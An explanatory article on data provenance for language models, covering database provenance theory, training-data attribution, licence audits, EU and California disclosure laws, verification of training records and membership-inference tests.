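# Data provenance for language models: what it can reveal about their origins and behaviour, and where its methods fail

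## What data provenance means for a language model

Data provenance is the origin of a piece of data and the history of its processing, whether recorded at the time or reconstructed afterwards. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it covers who wrote the text the model learned from, how that text reached the developer, and how it was filtered or rewritten on the way. A novelist may want to know whether a company trained a model on her book, while an engineer may want to know why a model keeps writing insecure code. Both would call this a question about provenance, but an answer for one is of little use to the other.

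### The word in archives and databases

Archivists use "provenance" to mean the origins, custody and ownership of an item. The dictionary of the Society of American Archivists adds that records of different origins should be kept apart to preserve their context. It also quotes a case that shows how a record can correctly name an item's last owner and still hide who made it. Some photographs from the work of a man named Worcester reached institutions through private collectors, and archivists filed them under the collectors' names, which obscured Worcester's part in them.

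The World Wide Web Consortium's standard *PROV-DM* (2013), the usual reference for provenance on the web, defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a thing. In one of its examples, a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The paint played a part in the activity of painting, but the picture does not derive from it. One thing derives from another only if the other influenced it, and by design the standard does not specify how to establish that influence.

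Database researchers got further because a database query is a precise procedure that they can break into steps. *Data Provenance*, a lecture by Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), uses a table of three composers: J.S. Bach (born 1685), G.F. Handel (1685) and W.A. Mozart (1756). A query selects every composer born before the average birth year, which is about 1709, so the result lists Bach and Handel.

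The number 1685 in Bach's line comes from the birth-year cell in Bach's own row. Bach is in the result because 1685 is below the average, which depends on every row, including Mozart's. If Mozart's row were deleted, the average would fall to 1685, Bach would no longer be below it, and the result would be empty. Bach's line therefore depends on Mozart's row, even though nothing in the line is copied from that row.

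*Why and Where* (2001) named the two notions. Where-provenance is the location from which a query extracted a value. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced the value's presence in the result. The researchers had more trouble with where-provenance, because two queries that always return the same result can differ in where a value came from. In the lecture, they listed a better account of where-provenance among their open problems, along with the treatment of averages and other aggregates.

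Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, reviewed the later theory using a fictional travel portal. In one example, a user queries the portal for agencies that offer boat tours. BayTours offers two, to Santa Cruz and to Monterey, and either is enough to put it in the result. Cheney and colleagues call a set of rows sufficient to produce a result a "witness", so BayTours has two. Someone who tested for causes by deleting one tour at a time would conclude that neither mattered. The same problem arises in studying training data, where thousands of pages may state the same fact.

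Several related terms get confused with provenance. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish them. They reserve provenance for the origin of data and lineage for its transformations over time. They define traceability as the ability to follow the links between data and outputs through the whole system, transparency as how much of that system is open to view, and interpretability as the extent to which a person can directly understand the model's internals.

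The distinction between provenance and lineage is not standard. Cheney and colleagues treat the two as synonyms, and W3C's definition of provenance covers processing as well as origin. This broader sense suits language models better, since heavy filtering can change a dataset as much as changing its source would. It also leaves "lineage" free for use in "model lineage", which means a model's descent from earlier models.

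The difference between transparency and interpretability is more likely to mislead readers. A company can make a model transparent by publishing every number inside it, but nobody can tell why the model gave a particular answer just by reading those billions of numbers. The survey is a thin guide to methods because its literature search stopped in March 2025 and its chapter on traceability is based on five papers, only one of which links a model's predictions to particular training examples.

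### How training breaks the trail

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The result depends on the model's weights, also called parameters: billions of numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. To score a whole text one could multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but the product soon becomes vanishingly small, so people add up the logarithms instead:

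$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. This log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text is under the model.

Training repeats one step over and over. The training program takes a batch of texts, computes their log-probability and works out the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the score would change if that weight moved a little. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the batch more probable. If $g_k$ is the average gradient on batch $k$ and $\eta$ the size of the step, the weights after $K$ steps are

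$$\theta_K = \theta_0 + \eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k(\theta_k)$$

Real training programs rescale the steps in various ways, which makes the formula longer and leaves the argument as it is.

The number of training steps is public for Olmo 3, a model family from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports 1,413,814 steps for the first training stage of the version with 7 billion weights, and 656,000 for the version with 32 billion. Each step of the smaller model processes about 4.2 million tokens. At the end of that stage, each weight in the smaller model is therefore a random starting value plus about 1.4 million small changes, each averaged over many unrelated texts.

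A database that stores 1685 as Bach's birth year can return the row and column it came from along with the value. A language model's weights have no such record, because training adds each update to them without keeping the updates separate. Storing every update of the smaller Olmo 3 model would take about $10^{16}$ numbers, and each update would still combine the effects of a whole batch of texts, without showing what any single text contributed.

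A page's contribution to a model is the difference between two whole training runs, one with the page and one without it. Even if somebody kept the archive text by text, it would not give this difference, because each gradient depends on the weights at that moment, and therefore on every earlier text. Removing one page from the first day's training would slightly change all the later updates.

Training also comes in stages, each with its own data. Pre-training is the long first stage, on bulk text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The later stages, called post-training, shape the model into an assistant. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference training follows, on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. A common form, direct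 preference optimization (DPO), raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model as it was when DPO began. In reinforcement learning, which often comes last, the model learns partly from text it generated itself. It produces answers, a checker scores them, and training favours the ones that score well.

A language model's provenance can also include other models. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer can also start from somebody else's weights, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists some documented cases. Zephyr-7B-β derives, through one intermediate model, from Mistral 7B, made by the French company Mistral AI, and Ai2's Tülu 3 derives from Meta's Llama 3.1. The provenance of Zephyr-7B-β and Tülu 3 includes the training data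 of these earlier models, even if their own developers never saw it.

Hohensinner and colleagues conclude that data loses its provenance when it is turned into parameters, unless somebody actively preserves it. One way to preserve it is to have the chatbot fetch documents first and answer from those, so that the sources are known from the start. The alternative is to search for supporting sources after the chatbot has answered, but they write that methods of this kind "do not genuinely trace sources to results".

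In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to build the label into the model itself. They gave each of five datasets a tag and trained two models of 8 billion weights to append the right tag to an answer whenever the prompt began with a special marker. The tag was right about 96% of the time on held-out questions, but a separate small model that sorted the finished answers by dataset did slightly better, at about 98%. On this test, a correct tag may therefore show only that the answer resembles the dataset. The tags remained accurate when the researchers cut the answers down to a single multiple-choice letter, while the accuracy of the outside methods fell sharply, though the tagged model still had the question in its prompt.

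Mo and colleagues deliberately tagged whole datasets. They argue that complex behaviour usually comes from the overall make-up of one or more datasets, and that removing a few flagged examples often doesn't eliminate it.

### What an outsider can inspect

How much of a model's data provenance outsiders can check depends on what the developer releases. With a closed model, they can send prompts and read the answers, and some services also return log-probabilities for the generated tokens. The developer keeps the weights and the training data private.

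An open-weight model is one whose parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. An outsider can also compute the log-probability of any text, take gradients, compare the weights with another model's, or train the model further. The training data usually remains private. Hohensinner and colleagues sort models only into open-weight and closed-weight, though they note that some open-weight models also disclose their data. For provenance, models with disclosed data deserve their own category, because even full access to the weights does not provide a list of the training data.

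A fully open model comes with its parameters, training data and training recipe. Ettinger and colleagues count Marin and Apertus in this group, along with their own Olmo. For Olmo 3, they released the tokens used in training, the larger pool of 9 trillion tokens from which the pre-training mix came, the code, the logs, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, uses 21 checkpoints from the first training stage alone. Only this level of openness lets outsiders search the training data directly or rerun the training with something left out.

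Few people can afford to exercise the right to rerun the training. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, which would cost $2.75 million to rent. Isolating the contribution of a single source would require a rerun at that cost, and one rerun may not be enough because training involves random choices.

### Five questions

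People who ask about a model's provenance may be asking any of five things.

- *What went in?* The answer is a training record: a statement by a developer or dataset maker of what data they used, where it came from and how they processed it.
- *Was this text in?* Where nobody can search the data, the method is membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Such a test needs a reference model, a comparison model ideally trained in the same way but without the text, since a model may find a sentence probable only because the sentence is ordinary. It also needs a known false-positive rate, the share of true negatives (here, texts the model never trained on) that the test wrongly flags.
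- *Which model does this one descend from?* This is the question of model lineage, and the descent can run through copied weights or through training on another model's outputs.
- *Which training text matches this output?* Text tracing finds training documents that match or support what a model wrote. It makes no claim that they caused it.
- *Which data caused this behaviour?* Data attribution estimates how an output or behaviour would change if the developer removed given training examples or gave them a different weight.

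The last of these has an exact form. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the part under suspicion, $\theta(D)$ the weights that training on $D$ produces, and $f$ some measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular sentence. The effect of $S$ is

$$\Delta(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta(D))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta(D \setminus S))\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the random choices in training, such as the order of the texts. Computing this directly takes at least two training runs. An influence function is a formula that approximates the change from gradients, without retraining.

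Everyday descriptions of data provenance can easily confuse finding training text that resembles a model's output with showing that the text caused it. When Ai2 announced Olmo 3, it wrote that the release lets people "trace model behavior back to its sources". Because the data and code are public, someone could retrain the model without a given source and see what changes. Searching the data for passages that resemble an answer takes far less computation, but it doesn't show that those passages influenced the answer.

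An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. A chatbot tells its users that a court convicted Marta Lindqvist, a structural engineer, of fraud, though no court ever did. Her lawyer asks the developer what went into the model, and the developer gives an honest list: a crawl of the public web, a licensed news archive, and a set of conversations generated by another company's model. The list doesn't mention her, as one would expect from a list of datasets.

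Lindqvist suspects that the claim came from a blog post that accused her years ago. The post was not in the training data, because the blog blocked the developer's crawler, but the claim could still have come from elsewhere on the web. The chatbot does descend from the other company's model, since it was trained on conversations which that model supplied. But when asked about Lindqvist, the other company's model responds that it has no information on her, so the claim seems to have reached the chatbot some other way.

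The developer next searches the training data for the chatbot's sentence and finds it word for word in a fact-checking article that quotes the accusation to deny it. Retraining without the article makes no difference, so a developer who assumed the matching text was the cause would have deleted an article defending Lindqvist without removing the claim. The claim disappears only when the engineers leave out about three hundred news reports of a fraud trial involving her former employer, in which she testified for the prosecution. None of the reports accuses her of anything, but together they put her name next to the word "convicted" often enough for the model to associate the two. As with the boat tours, leaving out any single report changes nothing.

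## Records of training data and the laws that require them

In the Lindqvist case, the developer honestly listed a web crawl, a news archive and another model's conversations, but a good training record would hold more. For each dataset, it would give the source (down to the website or publisher), the licence, the collection dates and the share of the training mix. It would also describe the filters and what they removed, and identify who wrote the text or, for synthetic text, which model generated it. Lindqvist's lawyer could then have seen that the blog was missing from the crawl and that the news sites covering the trial were in it, but not which of those sites had influenced the model.

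A dataset's size is a poor guide to its share of the training mix, because developers often repeat a small dataset that they value and take only a sample of a large one. Ten billion tokens of encyclopedia text used five times take up as much training as fifty billion tokens of web pages used once.

The practice of documenting datasets in this way goes back to 2018, when Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets". They took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply detailed information on every component, according to a briefing for the Virginia General Assembly. A datasheet covers why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is for, and who distributes and maintains it. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, promotes a similar format called the dataset card, according to the research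 institute ODI. Researchers have since proposed many other tools of this kind, and *From Reflection to Repair* (2026) reviews 59 papers on them.

### How records come apart

A datasheet describes a single dataset, but developers often train on collections of hundreds, and the records of where that data came from can become wrong without anyone lying. Suppose a university group turns forum posts into questions and answers and puts them on the code-sharing site GitHub, next to a script with a permissive licence. Someone else copies the data to Hugging Face and lists the script's licence as the data's, because it is the only one there. A company then merges the dataset with four hundred others and cites only the paper that describes the merged collection. The record now omits the forum and gives the wrong licence.

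*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) measured how common this is in 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, which contain 1,858 datasets. For each dataset, an annotator gathered every licence reported on GitHub, on Hugging Face, on the index Papers with Code and in the accompanying papers, then looked for one that the dataset's authors had attached to the data rather than the code. With advice from legal and industry experts, the team sorted the results by permitted use: commercial, non-commercial, academic only, or unspecified. If a dataset had several licences, the strictest one counted. Volunteers also searched about 500 papers by hand to find where the text had come from.

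GitHub listed no licence for 72% of the datasets, Papers with Code for 70% and Hugging Face for 69%. The annotators reduced the unspecified share to 31%. The paper's abstract also reports error rates above 50%. Hugging Face's licence category differed from the annotators' for 65% of the datasets, but most of those differences are omissions already counted above, where the site listed no licence and the annotators found one.

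By the paper's counts, Hugging Face gave a licence for 569 datasets, and the licence category was wrong for 309 of them, or 54%. The rate was 33% for GitHub and 14% for Papers with Code, so "more than half are wrong" is true only of Hugging Face. In 175 of Hugging Face's 309 errors, the annotators could find no licence for the data. In another 122, the site listed a dataset as open to commercial use although its authors had restricted it. Longpre and colleagues suspect that contributors often mistake a licence on code for a licence on data.

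Five collections supply 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets, so the percentages mostly describe those five. The categories also depend on how the team classified synthetic data. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs. The team counted those terms as a non-commercial licence, but noted that they are a contract and may not bind a third party who only downloads the outputs.

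A more basic limit is that the team recorded the licence a dataset's creators had chosen, but did not establish whether those creators had the right to choose it. Many had compiled other people's text. For about 7% of the datasets, the annotators could trace a source only to an undisclosed scrape of the web.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues returned to the problem in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) and found it worst in "datasets-of-datasets", which have no standard structure for preserving the original information. A later audit that added speech and video found that the relative coverage of the world's regions and languages had not significantly improved since 2013.

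Apache Sourcelume, an Apache Software Foundation project, tries to supply the missing structure. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes its common machine-readable format for a dataset's origin, chain of custody and licensing, and a registry to store the records. They have tried it on a public Danish training corpus. In a separate record for each model, the developer links to the dataset records by permanent identifiers and adds token counts and shares, so nobody has to recopy the details when datasets are merged. The developer can mark the model's record as complete, partial or undisclosed. Sourcelume puts licensing claims in a form that other people can look up and compare, but Nierbeck and Goodyear say it does not judge whether the claims are true.

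### What the EU and California require

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. This requirement also covers free and open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

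California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) applies to generative AI that developers make available to Californians, with a first deadline of 1 January 2026. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and treats retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes a system as a new release. Systems that serve only security, aircraft operation or federal defence are exempt. The table lists the statute's twelve topics beside the corresponding parts of the EU form.

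| Topic | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Provider, model version, date of release in the EU, any earlier model it modifies | Not among the twelve topics |
| Size | One of three ranges for each kind of data; for text, under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | Number of data points; ranges are enough |
| Kind of content | General description (fiction, press, code and so on) and languages | Types of data |
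| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one, meaning over 3% of the public data of its kind; a general description of the rest | Sources or owners |
| Licensed data | Whether commercial licences exist, and whether for text, images or something else | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Sources or owners |
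| Crawled data | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Sources or owners |
| Personal and user data | Whether the provider trained on user data, and from which of its services | Whether the data include personal information; whether they include aggregate consumer information |
| Synthetic data | Names of the generating models if they are on the market; information about any others | Whether the developer used synthetic data |
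| Intellectual property | How the provider respects opt-outs from data mining | Whether the data include protected material or are wholly in the public domain |
| Processing | Measures to remove illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data |
| Dates | Period of crawling, and the latest date of collection | Period of collection, whether it continues, and when the developer first used the data |
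| Purpose | No separate entry | How the data serve the system's purpose |

The EU form is more specific about crawled text, for which it requires a list of domains that outsiders can search. A provider that is a small business may give a shorter list, covering the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Domains are ranked by amount of content, which favours big sites, so a personal blog or a novelist's home page will almost always fall below the cut-off. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell the owners of such sites on request whether they scraped them.

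Other parts of the form reveal very little. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so providers can tick the same box for two models whose training data differ ten-thousandfold in size. Olmo 3, trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, would fall in this range. For commercially licensed data, providers need only confirm that they used it and give its type, such as "text", on the reasoning that the rights holders signed the contract and already know. The Commission explicitly leaves out the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets, and individual works, because the Act requires only a summary. The campaign group Open Future complains in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the form is much weaker than the blueprint the group had proposed.

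AB 2013 became vaguer and narrower as it moved through the legislature. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace its amendments in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. After opponents objected that the bill would expose trade secrets and that its terms were unclear, legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", allowed ranges in place of counts, and limited the bill to generative AI rather than artificial intelligence in general.

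Lindqvist's lawyer would learn different things from each law. The EU form would name the company's model that supplied the synthetic conversations, if that model is on the market, but would show only a ticked box for the news archive. In California, the developer would have to give the sources or owners of its datasets, perhaps including the archive, but could describe the conversations simply as synthetic.

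### A disclosure read closely

OpenAI's AB 2013 disclosure shows how little detail a "high-level" summary can contain. In a passage that Shen and colleagues quote, the company lists four kinds of data behind its systems: publicly available data, data it gets through partners, information from its users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data. Popular AI reports that the disclosure treats the company's systems together and dates the start of data collection to around 2018.

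ChatGPT users can learn from this disclosure that user data is a source and that there is a way to opt out, but a novelist can't learn whether the training data includes her book. "Publicly available" would cover a chapter on her own website, and perhaps a pirated copy on someone else's, but the disclosure lists no sites, publishers or datasets. The start date doesn't rule out older text, since a crawler running in 2018 could collect a page from 1998. Because several systems share one description, readers also can't tell which data went into which model.

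OpenAI also writes that it takes steps to "reduce the amount of personal information" in its datasets. This implies that some is left, but the statement doesn't specify what kind or how much. The four kinds of data cover nearly every route by which text can reach a developer, so it is hard to think of a discovery that would prove the passage false. A training record that is consistent with any conceivable fact is close to useless for checking.

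Google discloses a little more in its statement, which covers everything from Ads to Gemini. It says its datasets "may include" copyrighted material and that some contain aggregate consumer information "and/or" personal information. The statute lists those last two as separate topics, but Google combines them. Shen and colleagues rate Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three. They find that it gives some account of how the company acquired and processed data, but is still too general for an author or a privacy regulator to act on.

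Whether one collective description satisfies the statute is an open question. The law firm ECJ Law says it arguably does not, because a bare list of sources could leave readers unable to tell who supplied which dataset.

Developers can do better when they want to. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) built a scoring scheme of 242 measures for the EU summaries and applied it to the five they could find in January 2026. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), they reported that only the summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. The summary for the Swiss model Apertus got top marks throughout, but Apertus is fully open, so its makers had already decided to publish the data itself.

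### Enforcement, and xAI's challenge

In March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no EU training-data summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The duty to publish one had applied for seven months, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a missing or deficient summary.

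The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. By October, critics were objecting to the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

California's law contains no penalty, so it would probably be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue too, but Shen and colleagues point out that these plaintiffs must show a financial loss from the failure to disclose, which is harder than showing a loss from the copying. A frank disclosure may also give evidence to people suing over copyright or privacy, so a developer with something to hide takes less risk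 by saying little.

xAI has posted a disclosure, also in broad groups, while suing to stop the law. The case, *xAI v. Bonta*, rests mainly on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, a test under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. The company also argues that the statute is unconstitutionally vague, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking property. California answers that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which the state may require more freely, and that xAI has not identified a single secret it would have to publish.

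On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case went on. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, applied the less demanding test of intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the argument on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The question was fair, because the statute's list of twelve topics is expressly not exhaustive. Popular AI reported that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law during the case, so it will not settle the constitutional questions. The duty to disclose stays in force meanwhile.

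### Contents, decisions and secrets

The Commission argues that disclosure benefits several groups. Rights holders need to know what data a provider used before they can enforce their rights. Companies that build on a model can judge whether the data suit their users, and researchers can study the model's likely limits. Competitors and customers can see whether a provider trained on another model's outputs or on its own users' data. California adds that buyers could compare systems.

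Shen and colleagues examined what information each aim requires. A general description is enough for someone who wants to know whether a developer used any personal data. People checking for their own data, or authors checking for a book, need to query the training set and get a yes or no, and neither law requires developers to allow this. An auditor judging whether the data represent a population fairly would need a large random sample or the whole dataset. On their analysis, the laws are meant to protect individuals but require information only at the level of datasets.

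Will Orr, who studies how people build datasets, doubts that more detail of the same kind would fix this. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), he argues that a list of a dataset's contents gives little insight into why they are there or how anyone could object. Developers do not publish how their crawlers find new pages or which they fetch first, yet research on crawlers shows that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Someone reading a list of domains would at best see the imbalance, without learning that a ranking rule produced it. Orr also argues that documentation written afterwards makes a messy, improvised process look orderly, and so hides the points at which somebody could have chosen differently. *The social construction of datasets* (2024), which he wrote with Kate Crawford, describes that messiness, drawing on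 interviews with dataset creators.

Orr is right that decisions shape a dataset as much as sources do, but his objection to tidy stories applies even more strongly to the reasons given for those decisions. An auditor can compare a list of contents with the data. If a company writes that it dropped certain forums "for quality", however, the data can't show whether that was the motive. The filtering code and the settings it ran with are better evidence than an explanation written later, because someone can rerun the code and see what it removes. Ai2 released that kind of material with Olmo 3, though neither law requires it.

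Code and settings are also what commercial developers least want to share. xAI argues that competitors could learn which data to gather from even an incomplete list of its sources. That is hard to believe of phrases like "public internet data", which several companies have published without apparent harm. It is much more plausible for mixing proportions, filtering methods and exclusive data deals, because a competitor could copy an expensive discovery for free. But these details are also among the most useful for understanding a model's behaviour.

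It is also hard to tell whether a company is withholding information about its training data to protect trade secrets or to avoid lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues (2024) suggested that authorities could offer legal protection to companies that give regulators and the public the necessary information. A company that still refused would then find it harder to cite the risk of lawsuits as its reason.

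### How anyone could know that a record is true

Even a detailed record may list data that the developer never used, or leave out data that it did. Developers are more likely to deceive by omission, which is also harder to catch because a checker has to guess what is missing. An outsider with a particular text in mind can run a membership test on the model. Data owners can also plant unique strings, called canaries, in their text before anyone collects it, then look for traces of them in the model. Consent and payment leave no mark on a model's behaviour, and Shen and colleagues expect false claims about them to come to light mainly through complaints from people who know the facts.

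Even a court can find it difficult to establish what a model was trained on. In September 2026, a federal judge in California considered Meta's disclosure that it had used nine magazine issues from a period of 17 years for training. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The number looked implausible, which is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove that Meta left anything out.

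Courts can also let plaintiffs inspect training data, as one did in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector who searches for exact phrases will miss paraphrases and translations of the same work.

Regulators have struggled even with food labels, which are much simpler. According to Shen and colleagues, 48% of the products the US Food and Drug Administration sampled in 1994 were mislabelled for vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random sampling. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in juice, but no comparable instrument exists for a trained model. The EU's AI Office has also ruled out checking individual works.

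### Checking a record by rerunning part of the training

A developer could instead keep evidence during training that lets others test the record. Shen and colleagues list this as a direction for research, in which the developer commits to a dataset before training and then proves that each training step used only data from it. The simplest version relies on repeating training steps.

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes. The developer combines the hashes into a single one and publishes it, which fixes the dataset without revealing it.
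2. The developer also fixes the random starting weights and the order in which documents will enter the batches.
3. During training, it saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and publishes the checkpoint's hash.
4. Afterwards, a verifier picks some intervals at random. For each one, the developer hands over the opening checkpoint and the logged batches. The verifier checks them against the published hashes, repeats the training steps, and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint.
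5. Finally, the verifier confirms that the last checkpoint is the model the developer released.

If the developer added undeclared text during an interval, repeating the logged steps should produce different weights. Even an honest developer's weights never match exactly, because processors round numbers, and adding them in a different order gives slightly different results. The verifier therefore has to accept small discrepancies, and a dishonest developer can try to keep the effect of undeclared text within that margin.

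Suppose a fraction $f$ of the intervals contain undeclared data and the verifier repeats $k$ of them. If every repetition of a bad interval exposes it, the chance of catching the developer is roughly

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^k$$

The first training stage of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, for example, had 656,000 steps, so saving a checkpoint every thousand steps would create 656 intervals. For training to resume exactly, a checkpoint usually has to include two running averages for each weight as well as the weight itself. At four bytes per number, that comes to 384 gigabytes per checkpoint and about 250 terabytes in total. Repeating seven intervals would cost roughly $30,000, if the $2.75 million estimate for the whole training is spread evenly.

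Those seven repetitions would expose a developer who had tampered with a tenth of the intervals about 52% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes 29 repetitions and costs around $120,000. But if the undeclared data are all in one interval, seven repetitions would find them only about 1% of the time. A novel of 130,000 tokens would fill only about a thirtieth of one training step for the smaller Olmo 3 model. Spot checks can therefore show that a record of the training data is broadly right, but they will almost certainly miss a hidden book. To rule one out, the verifier would have to repeat the whole training run, and even then the effect of a single text might be too small to distinguish from rounding differences.

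Dishonest developers can also try to construct false logs that pass the comparison. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme called proof-of-learning in 2021. Two years later, Congyu Fang, Jia and others published *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*. If the verifier never checks that the starting weights were random, a developer can start from a model already trained on undeclared data and honestly log only the training that follows.

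Repeating the training also requires the verifier to see the data, so the trade-secret objection applies here too. Shen and colleagues mention two ways to avoid this. Sealed hardware could run the training and certify what it ran, or the developer could supply a cryptographic proof that anyone can check without seeing the data. They list efficiency as an unsolved problem for cryptographic methods. They also point out a weakness in hashes, which is that changing one comma in a document produces an entirely different hash. A novelist who hashes her own manuscript would find no match if the developer had merely reformatted it.

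None of these methods can establish where a file came from. If a developer labels a folder of scraped articles "licensed news" before computing the hashes, the training will still reproduce exactly and every check will pass. The checks will also pass if the developer records model-written text as human-written. Detecting either false record requires checking a contract, asking a witness or examining the text itself.

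## Testing whether a text was in the training data

A novelist who doubts a developer's record can use membership inference to judge from the model's behaviour whether her book was in the training data. Researchers call a text that was in the data a member and any other text a non-member. They usually call the tests "attacks", a term from privacy research, where early researchers studied whether an outsider could tell if a particular person's DNA was in a study.

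Training on a text should make it more probable under the model than it would have been if the developer had left it out. An outsider can often measure the text's current probability but has to guess what it would have been otherwise, and most of the problems with membership inference come from that guess.

### How the scores work

The simplest score is a text's average log-probability per token, written $L_M(x)$ for a text $x$ and a model $M$. Papers usually report either the loss, $-L_M(x)$, or the perplexity, $e^{-L_M(x)}$. A loss-based test flags a text as a member of the training data if its loss is below some threshold. This favours clichés, because any competent model of English gives "thank you for your patience" a high probability, whichever emails it trained on. A page of difficult poetry can have a high loss even if it was in the data.

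One correction divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, because repetitive text compresses well. Another, called Min-K%, averages only the least probable K% of the tokens. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "She kept her late husband's teeth in the sugar bowl." A model that never trained on it will predict "her" and "in" easily, but will give "teeth" and "sugar" very low probabilities. If a model gives even those two words fairly high probabilities, the sentence may have been in its training data. Averaging over all ten words would hide this, so Min-K% with K set to 20 averages only the two least probable.

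A reference model offers a more direct correction. The tester computes the same score under a second model and subtracts:

$$R(x) = L_M(x) - L_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Difficult poetry is improbable under both the model being tested and the reference model, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the effect of its difficulty. The subtraction only makes sense if the reference model did not also train on the text. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* that this is hard to establish.

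*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, the most demanding method in common use. In its full form, the tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without. Each group's losses on the text form a distribution, and the tester checks which distribution the real model's loss fits better.

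All these scores need log-probabilities, which a closed service may not provide for text that a user supplies. Hallinan and colleagues devised a test that needs only the model's written output. They give the model the opening of a document, sample many continuations, and measure how much of the real continuation appears in them as runs of matching words. They treat a close match as evidence that the document was in the training data.

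### Why the early results misled

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Several early papers reported AUCs of around 0.8 on language models.

To measure a test's accuracy, researchers need texts they know were in the training data (members) and texts they know were not (non-members), but developers of large models rarely publish their data. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, infers membership from dates instead. Its members are extracts from Wikipedia articles written before 2017, which a model released in 2023 had very probably trained on. Its non-members come from articles written after 2023. A similar benchmark for books compares famous literature with books published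 after 2023.

The training texts and the texts they are compared with differ in much more than membership. For example, a reader can tell that an article mentioning a 2023 referendum wasn't in the training data of a model built before then. Debeshee Das and others built classifiers that did not use the model, and on several published benchmarks these outperformed the best reported membership inference attacks. The attacks may also have been detecting dates and topics.

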